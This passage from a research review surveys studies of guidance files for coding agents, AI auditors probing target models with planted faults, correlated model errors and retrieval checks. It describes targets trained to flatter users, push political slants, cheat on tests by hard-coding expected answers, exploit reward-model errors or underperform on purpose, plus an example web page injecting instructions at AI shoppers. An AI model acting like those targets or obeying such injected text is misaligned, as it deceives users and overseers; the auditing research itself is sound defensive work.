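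The most successful self-written guide was specific to one web page, whose layout shifted as it loaded. The guide named the faulty components and listed the identifiers that the grader would check, so it would be of little use on another page. Claude Code passed every time with this guide and never with the curated skill.

### Why few trials make harmless skills look harmful

Curated skills also appeared to hurt performance on 13 of the 87 tasks, where Li and colleagues report score drops of up to 7.4 points. After reading the runs, they argue that the methods in some skills are too elaborate, or replace a simpler approach that the agent would have used successfully.

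Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, tested whether such losses exceed what chance would produce. They reanalysed 8,769 public runs from the benchmark, divided into 1,531 cells. Each cell holds one pairing's runs on one task, usually three with the curated skills and three without. The score was lower with the skills in 206 cells.

A small example shows how easily chance produces a loss. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing a task and a skill makes no difference. In three runs, the chance of each number of passes is:

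| Passes out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.7% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 34.3% |

The chance that the runs with and without the skill produce the same number of passes is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, about 35%. The other 65% splits evenly between apparent gains and apparent losses, so the skill looks harmful about a third of the time even though it has no effect. Any apparent loss is at least 33 points, because each run is a third of the score.

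Averaging over the 18 pairings reduces the noise but leaves a good deal of it. If every pairing had the same 70% chance of passing, the typical chance error in a task's average change would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{3 \times 18}} \approx 0.088$$

or about 9 points. A drop of 7.4 points or more would then occur about one time in five with a skill that did nothing. For this kind of data, Zhang and Long calculate that three trials per condition can reliably detect only losses above roughly 24 to 30 points. With ten trials, the lower figure falls to about 13. Among the 83 tasks in their data, they found a statistically significant gain on 30 and a significant loss on none.

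They also shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" within each cell to see how many losses chance would produce. The average was 368, far above the 206 in the real data. Some skills could still be harmful, for two reasons. Very helpful skills inflate the number expected by chance, because when a skill turns three failures into three passes, shuffling the labels makes that cell a loss half the time. And in 921 cells, the agent failed every run without the skill, so its score could not fall.

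Zhang and Long also tested for harm by setting aside one run per condition and using the remaining runs to pick out the cells in which a skill seemed harmful. In those cells, the average loss was 55.6 points in the runs used to select them and 6.9 points in the runs set aside, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.9. Some curated skills therefore probably do lower success, but there were too few runs to identify which ones.

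The reanalysis also slightly lowers the measured benefit of curated skills. In three tasks, the skill contained a grading rule that the task description left out. One task required the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate, correct to within ten metres, and only the skill named the map projection that gives the expected distance. Without these three tasks, the average gain in this data falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points.

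### What the criticism means for self-written skills

Zhang and Long's argument about few trials does not overturn the finding that self-written skills lowered scores. They did not analyse those runs, and their criticism concerns claims about single tasks. The self-written result is an average over 87 tasks with three runs each, or 261 runs per condition for each pairing. Even if every run had a 50% chance of success, the typical chance error would be about 4.4 points for one pairing and 2.5 for the average of all three. The average loss was 10.3 points, about four times that 2.5-point error.

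The doubts about this result come from the procedure. Many agents may never have read the guides, some runs are missing, and Claude Code ran at a higher effort setting with self-written skills than without skills. The loss reflects the whole process of writing, storing and finding a guide, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy an agent loses by reading advice from a model.

### Separating the advice from its length

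When a skill lowers a score, the cause may be its advice or simply the added text. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, distinguished the two by also testing an irrelevant skill of almost the same length. They used 31 public skills and 50 web development projects with 20 tasks each, judged 117 skill-project pairs to be a good match, and ran four models three times on each pair. The text of SKILL.md was always in the input, so the models didn't have to find it.

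The total effect of the matching skill is then the sum of two differences:

$$\underbrace{P_{\text{skill}} - P_{\text{none}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{P_{\text{irrelevant}} - P_{\text{none}}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{P_{\text{skill}} - P_{\text{irrelevant}}}_{\text{content}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks that the model solved within two attempts.

| Model | Total | Length | Content |
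|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 points | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 points | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 points | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.0 points | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The irrelevant skill accounted for most or all of the loss in Sonnet and Qwen. It made little difference to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, which did slightly worse with the matching skill than with the irrelevant one. Yang and Fan conclude that length distracts Sonnet and Qwen, while content misleads GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. If so, a shorter skill would help the first two models, but the other two would need better advice.

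That division is tentative. Sonnet's overall score varied by up to 4.4 points between runs under the same condition, as large as the biggest effect in the table. An irrelevant skill also contains instructions, perhaps for a different programming framework, that a model may try to follow, so part of the "length" effect may come from bad advice.

Matching skills increased token use by 72% to 91% for three of the models and by 394% for DeepSeek. The losses were clearest on easy tasks, where the models needed the least help and lost 4.0 to 10.7 points.

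In one case, reasonable advice in a skill led Sonnet to fail a test that it passed without a skill. The task was to build a form for adding a blog post, and Sonnet's first version used "Create Blog" as both the heading and a button label. The test searched for that phrase, found it twice and failed. Without a skill, Sonnet renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. The skill recommended labels that repeat the name of the action, so with the skill Sonnet chose "Create Blog Post", which still contained the phrase, and the test failed again. Because later tasks build on earlier ones, the failure ended that run at the fourth of the project's 20 tasks.

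The same skill could help one model and harm another. On one database project, a skill raised Sonnet's success from 33% to 67% and lowered DeepSeek's from 42% to 20%. Across all 117 combinations, the effect on one model was almost unrelated to the effect on any other. Random variation would make any real relationship look weaker, but a developer still can't assume that a skill that helps one model will help another.

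### Public skills in ordinary software work

A larger test of public skills found almost no average effect. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 software engineering skills, using a model to write ten tasks for each based on what the skill was supposed to teach. Four pairings of harness and model each attempted every task once with the skill and once without. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them.

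Of the 98 skills, four helped significantly, two did significant harm and 92 had no significant effect. An earlier version, with 49 skills, found no improvement from 39 of them. At a threshold of p < 0.05, chance alone would produce about five significant results among 98 skills, so six is hardly surprising. The two largest effects are more convincing because each went in the same direction in all four pairings. A skill for Viper, a library that handles program settings, raised the average share of checks passed by 17.7 points. Without the skill, agents ignored the library in half of the runs and often wrote a weaker substitute. A skill for asyncio, a Python tool for running several operations at once, lowered the average by 17.0 points.

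Some skills led agents to override the task's instructions. One task required four files in a folder called "ci". Without a skill, Claude Code with the model Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. With a skill for GitHub's automation system, it copied a template that named a different folder, put the files there and failed 14 checks. The template was correct for its usual purpose, so checking it for factual errors would not have revealed the problem. In 39 of the 118 losses of at least 50 points, the agent had misplaced the required file or failed to produce it.

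These results seem to conflict with the 16.6-point gain from curated skills in SkillsBench, but the tasks were very different. Li and colleagues chose tasks that depend on specialist procedures and rejected those that agents could solve without guidance. Without skills, their agents passed only a third of the tasks. Han and colleagues' agents already passed three-quarters of the checks without skills, so skills had less room to improve their results. The skills in SkillsBench were also unusually good, with an average quality rating of 10.1 out of 12.

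### Machine-written skills that helped

Agents can write more useful skills after they have solved a task. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 75 tasks from SkillsBench with three harnesses, all running GPT-5.5. Each agent first attempted the tasks without skills. When it solved a task, it turned the record of a successful run into a skill, then attempted the same task five more times.

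| Harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| Claude Code | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| MUSE-Autoskill | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

Skills that the agents wrote themselves raised all three agents' scores, by 1.8 to 6.5 points. MUSE-Autoskill, the researchers' own harness, checks each new skill before storing it and revises any that fail. Only 8% of its skills came with their own tests, so most of the checking relied on trial runs and the record of the original success.

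The agents produced skills for only 44 to 47 of the 75 tasks, and the others counted as failures. The figures imply that this scoring made little difference, because the agents scored zero or almost zero on those other tasks anyway. The gains therefore came from tasks that an agent could already solve some of the time. A skill based on one success made further successes more frequent. That is useful for repeated work, but it is weak evidence that skills help on new tasks. Lin and colleagues warn that retesting on the original task may overstate the benefit.

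Skills based on a single success sometimes made results worse. For a heating-control task, the skill recorded a method of choosing settings that had worked in one simulation. Success with MUSE-Autoskill then fell from 80% to 20%, because random variation in later runs sometimes led the same method to unstable settings. On a separate benchmark of 100 problems based on 20 tasks, self-written skills added 1 to 5 points, while human-written ones added 29 to 30. Each agent tried each problem only once per condition, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

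The procedure can also come from working code. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence*, used models to write roughly a million skills from 19,769 popular repositories. To check a skill, one model tried to rebuild the original code from the skill alone, and another compared the two versions. In a sample of the accepted descriptions, human reviewers judged 92% accurate. The resulting collection is called CodeSkillBank.

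In the main test, an agent wrote a draft, reviewed it using retrieved skills and then revised it. The baseline had the same review step without skills. Across nine model settings and eight benchmarks, the average score rose from 42.9 to 47.9. Scores improved in 57 of the 72 comparisons, stayed the same in six and fell in nine.

Part of the gain on software tasks may come from leaked answers. SWE-bench tasks come from past fixes to popular projects, and the skills came from popular projects as they stood in April 2026. Unless the builders excluded the tested projects, some skills may describe code that already contains the fix. Leaked fixes can't easily explain the gains in competition mathematics, which occurred in most settings.

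Shorter skills worked at least as well as full ones. On one set of programming problems, summarizing the skills cut the added text by 89%. DeepSeek's DS4-Flash scored 31.8% with the summaries and 28.4% with the full skills, while a Qwen model's score did not change. Putting skills in the first prompt, before the agent had a draft, helped DS4-Flash but gave Qwen less consistent gains.

Tong and colleagues also built three rival skill collections from records of agents' attempts at other tasks. DS4-Flash averaged 27.9 to 32.8 over seven benchmarks with these collections and 49.5 with CodeSkillBank. Its scores without any skills average 41.6, so the rival collections apparently lowered its score by about 9 to 14 points. The researchers built these versions themselves, and the original designers might have achieved better results. MUSE-Autoskill's skills also came from an agent's own attempts,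 but they recorded successes on the same tasks that the agent then repeated.

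## Summaries and model descriptions given to AI auditors

An AI auditor questions another model, the target, to find out whether it has an unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Unlike a coding agent with a guidance file, which knows what it has to build, the auditor doesn't know what it is looking for. Extra context can point it towards the unwanted behaviour or away from it. Researchers usually test auditors on targets in which they have planted a known fault, because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults.

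### One investigator and 56 targets

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 target models in *AuditBench* by training each of 14 behaviours into Llama-3.3-70B in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, depend on the subject. The targets rarely admit to their behaviour when asked.

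The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could give the target instructions, send it messages and hold long conversations with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The experimenters ran the investigator 16 times on each target with ordinary chat alone, and 16 times with each of 12 added tools, for a total of 896 runs per condition. Chat alone is the no-context baseline.

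| What the investigator had | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from another auditing system | 30.9% |
| Chat in which an internally steered copy also answered | 22.3% |
| Chat and the best tool, which collects many samples of the target's writing | 58.0% |

The difference between two of these figures typically varies by about two points through chance, so the 4.6-point loss with the summaries is probably real for these targets. It might not hold for a different set of behaviours, because the summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others.

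### Summaries that narrowed the search

The summaries came from Petri, an automated auditor that turns short scenario descriptions into conversations with a target. The experimenters ran its 106 standard scenarios three times on each target. A judging model scored every conversation for how concerning and bizarre the target's behaviour was. The investigator could read summaries of the 50 highest-scoring conversations and open the full text of any of them.

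With the summaries, the investigator identified the target that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified the target that withholds information when a user might harm animals in only 37, down from 60. These two changes almost cancel, so nearly all of the overall loss of about 41 runs came from the other twelve behaviours combined.

Deference to a user often shows only over several turns. Petri's long conversations gave it time to appear, while the investigator's short tests found it less consistently. The concern for animals was easy to find by asking, and here the summaries seem to have hurt because investigators relied on them instead of asking. Investigators that read summaries probed the target about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. In half of the runs with summaries, the investigator used its probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether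 the target was trying to preserve itself, which investigators without summaries almost never considered.

The investigator's 25,000-token limit covered only what it wrote itself, so it could have read all 50 summaries and still asked as many questions as before. Making every investigator ask the same number of questions would show how much of the loss came from asking fewer.

The scenarios were also a poor match for the task. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that most of them give the target a chance to commit sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours. An accurate summary of a conversation could therefore still mislead the investigator. With false sub-agent reports, by contrast, the harm came from agents repeating an error they had read.

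### False leads from a steered copy

Another tool steered the target towards honesty, using the difference in the target's internal activity between an honest and a dishonest answer. For each question, the investigator received the target's normal and steered answers together.

The steered copies often claimed faults that the targets did not have. For example, a target's only planted behaviour might be flattery, while its steered copy claims that it secretly wants to avoid being shut down. The normal answer contains no such claim, so the difference looks like a discovery, and the investigator asks its next questions about shutdown instead of noticing the flattery.

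Whether steering hurt depended on the version used. In the group of targets that was easiest to audit, the honesty version scored 11 points below ordinary chat, but a second version, based on prompts that tend to draw out admissions, beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

How the experimenters chose the steering strength may have contributed to the problem. They compared strengths by how often the steered answers gave evidence of the true behaviour, while checking that the text stayed coherent. They did not penalise settings that produced false admissions, although a false admission could make an investigator waste much of its effort.

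### Why good evidence did not lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" to describe how a tool can produce accurate evidence when tested alone and still not help the investigator that uses it. In one of their stand-alone tests, a judging model that had been told the planted behaviour read each output and decided whether it pointed to that behaviour. An investigator has the much harder task of picking the same clue out of many others without being told the answer.

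The first of three proposed reasons for the gap is that investigators use good tools too little. One tool had the target continue a piece of plain text, outside the usual chat format. In two-thirds of the runs that offered this tool, investigators never used it. A version with a helper model, which wrote 20 or 100 varied openings and returned all the continuations at once, became the best tool in the comparison. Adding a helper also improved two other tools. Without the helper, all three scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, slightly below ordinary chat. With it, they scored between 51.6% and 58.0%.

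The second reason is noise, which includes the false admissions and the summaries of unrelated scenarios. One call to the best tool could return 100 continuations of up to 128 tokens each, so long output is not necessarily noisy. The unaltered target wrote those continuations, and the investigator had to interpret them itself. The summaries reflected another model's assessment of what was important, and the steered answers came from an altered model. That difference may matter more than the amount of text, although the experiment did not test it separately.

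The third reason is that even clear evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the tests' expected answers. A tool that labels patterns in a model's internal activity returned labels about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These labels were relevant, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but investigators misread it as an attempt to please the user.

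The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on only two of the four groups of targets. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools scored below ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

### Descriptions that supplied a missing topic

Machine-written descriptions sometimes helped a lot. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. The experimenters ran each target model on 50 general prompts and gave the investigator the oracle's descriptions of the target's activations.

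One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 14 of 16 with the oracle's descriptions. An investigator that has no reason to mention regulation may never see the behaviour. Once a description names the topic, the investigator can check by asking about a few laws.

That difference is far too large to be chance, but it comes from a selected case, and the target was one of twelve on which the researchers had developed their tools. The best tool did equally well, with 15 of 16. Across all the tools that read or changed internal activity, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group of targets, stayed about the same in another and fell by almost four percentage points in the remaining two.

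A target can also describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model report what it has learned to do. With these reports, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool. Both figures predate a correction to the benchmark. Faulty training data had made some targets add invented user messages to their answers, so those targets were retrained. The best tool's 58.0% comes from the corrected targets, so the size of the add-on's lead is uncertain.

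The add-on often reports behaviours that a model does not have. It claimed deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not. Its training included a stage that favoured accurate reports over invented ones, which may be why it helped while the honesty steering did harm. The scoring was lenient, because an investigator could make nine wrong guesses out of ten and still succeed, whereas in a real audit someone would have to follow up all ten.

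### Execution summaries for benchmark auditors

Auditors can also look for faults in a test instead of a model. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had five models check the instructions, reference solutions and grading programs of scientific tasks for agents. In one faulty task, the reference solution read a different data file from the one named in the instructions.

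Part of the study used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had identified 24 separate problems. Each auditor checked the tasks once with only the test materials and once with an added summary of how an agent had carried out each task. An exact match means the auditor found the same underlying problem as the experts, and a partial match means it flagged the right area.

| Auditor (out of 24 problems) | Exact matches | Exact or partial matches |
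|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 → 16 | 23 → 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 → 10 | 14 → 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 → 12 | 21 → 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 → 8 | 14 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 → 8 | 19 → 18 |

The summaries raised Flash's exact recall from 45.8% to 66.7% and lowered Opus's from 54.2% to 33.3%. The samples are too small to show that summaries help weaker models and distract stronger ones. Even if Opus lost five problems and gained none, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and the same is true of Flash's gain. If either model's results also changed in the other direction on some problems, the evidence would be weaker. Pro's score fell by only one problem, and the two Gemini models, whose answers vary from run to run, ran only once in each condition. In total, the five auditors made 53 exact matches without the summaries and 54 with them.

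Some of Opus's loss may also come from the scoring. Its total of exact and partial matches fell by only one, so it mostly still flagged the right areas, but less precisely. The line between exact and partial is uncertain, since three models that judged the pooled results of all five auditors counted 20, 19 and 17 exact matches.

The summaries did help with one problem that no auditor had matched exactly before. A task asked for an "enrichment" analysis of genes, which can mean either of two statistical methods, and the summary showed which one an agent had run.

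Complete programs were more useful than summaries, at least on a different benchmark with 12 confirmed defects. Adding the code an agent had written raised exact recall for four of the five models and left Gemini 3.1 Pro unchanged, increasing total matches from 38 to 46. Tu and colleagues suggest that the value of such evidence depends on how detailed it is. A program shows every choice the agent made, including the one that exposes the fault, which a summary can leave out. However, programs and summaries were tested on different tasks, and the 12 defects came from the auditing project itself, so they may favour its methods.

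### Audits with stronger investigators

Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better investigators may need less help to use their tools well. Two later studies used stronger models, though on different tasks.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a single target model with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor had to discover that the habits all came from the target exploiting known errors in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Some auditors received text descriptions of the target's activations, written by a model trained so that a second model could reconstruct the activations from the text.

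According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with these descriptions found the cause in 12% to 15% of runs when they could not see the target's training data. Auditors without the descriptions found it in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading internal activity. The descriptions can contain false details, including phrases that never appeared in the text the target was reading, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and confirm them by other methods.

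The descriptions did not help when the auditors could search the text from the target's first stage of training. That text included documents about the reward model's errors, and a simple search usually found them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the descriptions "almost a distraction" from this approach.

Auditors that could also search the data from later training did worse than those limited to the first stage. They seemed to assume that the fault had begun in later training and searched mainly there, although the first-stage documents were still available. Here the extra material was genuine training data, and it hurt the auditors' work by making a wrong guess easier to pursue. Using a stronger investigator therefore did not remove the problem seen with the Petri summaries, at least on this one target.

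Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested natural behaviours instead of planted ones. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short program could return in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the original exchange and a proposed edit of this kind, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour.

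Three tools for reading the model's activations, including activation oracles and text descriptions like those in Anthropic's audit, did not improve the predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. Useful outputs from the tools corrected some predictions, but unhelpful or misleading outputs offset the gains.

The difference between the tasks may explain why descriptions helped so much with the target that was sceptical of regulation but not at all in the prediction test. In AuditBench, the investigator lacked a topic to ask about. In the prediction test, the question already named the suspected cause and the behaviour, and the predictor needed to know whether one caused the other. The text descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

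Planted behaviours may also leave clearer traces inside a model than natural ones do. *AuditBench* lists this among its limitations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of a test model's realism correlate with how well auditing methods work on it. That study does not show that realism causes the difference, but the correlation is a reason not to assume that a tool that works on planted behaviours will also work on natural ones.

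## How a system can decide which inputs to trust

An auditor with a summary, an agent with a search result and a vision-language model with a caption all need a way to decide how much the text should change their answers. Probability theory gives an exact rule when the question is yes-or-no and the source is independent.

### A rule for two sources that disagree

Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer is yes, and a source gives the answer no. Let $c$ be the model's confidence and $r$ the share of questions the source gets right. The source answers no with probability $r$ if the truth is no, and with probability $1-r$ if the truth is yes. By Bayes' rule, its answer lowers the model's log-odds for yes by the source's own log-odds:

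$$L = \log\frac{c}{1-c} - \log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The model should keep its answer if $L$ is positive and switch if $L$ is negative.

| Source is right | Log-odds, model minus source | Chance that the model's answer is right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 2.197 − 1.386 = 0.811 | 69% | Keep |
| 90% of the time | 2.197 − 2.197 = 0 | 50% | Either |
| 95% of the time | 2.197 − 2.944 = −0.747 | 32% | Switch |

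The rule amounts to following whichever of the two is more reliable, with less confidence than before. Extra answer options change little: with four options, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the first row falls from 69% to 66%, because both answers might now be wrong. The rule describes what a model should do, whereas a similar formula predicted how vision-language models actually weigh a caption against a picture.

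The model's confidence and the source's accuracy are both hard to estimate. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If only 70% of them are right, the system should trust a source that is right 80% of the time over the model, because when the two disagree and one of them is right, the model's answer has only a 37% chance of being correct.

A source's reliability also depends on the setting in which it is used. The same search program might answer nearly every question about capital cities correctly, but far fewer about yesterday's news. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) points out that no single input shows how often inputs are right in a given setting. Someone has to estimate that rate from past cases with known answers.

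### Errors that models share

The rule also assumes that the source and the model make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when the source is another language model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models err together. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

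$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a model errs 10% of the time and a source errs 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 2% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6 percentage points, so both are wrong 8% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
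| Both right | 72% | 78% |
| Only the model right | 18% | 12% |
| Only the source right | 8% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Model right, given that they disagree | 69% | 86% |
| Model right, given that they agree | 97% | 91% |

When two inputs share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Here, agreement raises confidence from 90% to only 91%, instead of the 97% it would reach if their errors were independent. When the inputs disagree, the more accurate one is even more likely to be right than it would be with independent errors.

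Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Some of this overlap may occur because one wrong option is more plausible than the others. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that range comes from other research.

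A vote among models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Newer models have the same weakness. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong. That is 5.2% of the set, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 8%. If every model gets a problem wrong, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can produce the right one.

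Choosing a checker from a different model family did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models. They used simple classifiers to label claims true or false based on each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The large differences between the models' own error rates affected these results more than the modest drop in correlation did.

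Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The system asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and also accept the true one in 6 of them. The test finds those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, in which both models reject the true claim, because that pattern looks the same as agreement on the truth.

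### Before input: predicting whether retrieval will help

A system can try to avoid the conflict by leaving out passages that are likely to make its answer worse. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) trained programs to predict how much retrieval would improve the answer to each question. They had two models, with 8 and 10 billion parameters, answer thousands of questions with and without five retrieved passages, and trained each predictor on the difference between the two answers' scores. For a new question, the system includes the passages only if the predicted gain is positive.

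| What the predictor reads | Correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|
| Statistics about the question's words | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| The question and the passages | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The answering model's internal state, with and without the passages | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| The question, the passages and both finished answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The question alone is almost no help in predicting how much search results will improve the answer, because that depends on what the search found and what information the model already has. The predictor that uses the model's internal state has access to both, and it works before the model starts writing an answer, with or without the search results. The most accurate predictor needs both answers, so it doesn't save any work.

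The next table shows Falcon3-10B's average answer quality with keyword search, as scored by GPT-4o from 0 to 1. The selective system uses the internal-state predictor.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always retrieve | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| Retrieve when a gain is predicted | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| Perfect choice for every question | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

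Selective retrieval achieved about 30% of the improvement that perfect choices would bring on two of the question sets, and 8% on HotpotQA, where the gain could be due to chance. The benefit shrank with a better search program, and disappeared for Falcon on HotpotQA, because better passages do less harm and skipping them therefore helps less. Dado and colleagues also trained a separate predictor for each question set, using 24,000 questions of the same kind as the test questions. A live system receives a changing mixture of questions, and a predictor trained on one kind may not work on another. The gate in front of image tools in *ToolGate* had a similar limit. It saved many calls but raised accuracy very little on questions it had not been trained on.

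### Before input: checking whether the passages suffice

Another check tests only whether the passages could answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

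Whether an answer depended on a passage is a stricter test than whether the passage is relevant, and relevance scores can't replace it. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the passages an answer depended on by using keyword matching and similarity of meaning. Both methods were almost perfect when the other passages were about unrelated questions, but no better than guessing when the other passages came from the same search and lacked the answer. Removing one passage at a time and measuring how much less probable the answer became was slower but still worked. This method shows which passages the model used, but not whether they were true.

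A language model can judge fairly well whether a passage is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The check doesn't require the right answer, so a system can run it on live questions. For the same reason, it accepts false evidence, such as a passage that names Munich as the capital of Germany.

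Rejecting every insufficient passage would also be too strict. The larger models tested answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient context. They already knew some of the answers, guessed correctly on some yes-or-no questions, and sometimes combined a partial clue from the passages with their own knowledge.

Models also abstained less often when given any context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict which answers would be wrong, and withheld those answers. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by between 2% and 10%. One model gained nothing on the hardest question set because the fitted formula gave the sufficiency label no weight.

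Both kinds of check also have to be very accurate when the input is long. In the tests that varied the proportion of hard distractors, removing them barely improved the accuracy of the answers until almost all were gone.

### At input: authority and reliability

A system can state where each passage in the input came from. AI companies' published rules for their models treat a passage's source mainly as a question of authority, meaning whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool outputs, quoted text and attached files no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has the same rule for documents, search results and tool outputs.

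Refusing an input's commands is different from doubting its facts. Suppose an agent comparing suitcases opens a shop's page that lists one suitcase's weight as 2 kg and tells AI systems to recommend that suitcase above all others. The rules on authority determine what the agent should do with the instruction, but not whether the suitcase weighs 2 kg. A user with authority over the task can still be wrong about a fact, and a calculator's results deserve more trust than most people's mental arithmetic even though it has no authority to give orders.

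Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Like the worked rule, this guidance ties trust to the source's reliability. It leaves Claude to judge how reliable a given source is and how strong its own belief must be to outweigh that source.

Labels have had little effect in experiments so far. Marking search results as high or low in reliability changed how often agents adopted false ones by only a few percentage points. *Astute RAG*, a method that groups a model's own knowledge with retrieved passages, labels each passage to show whether it came from the model or from retrieval. Removing these labels lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%, and accuracy rose on one of the four question sets. A label can only convey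 information the system already has about a source, and the label "external" applies to both a medical journal and a joke on a forum.

### After input: choosing between two answers

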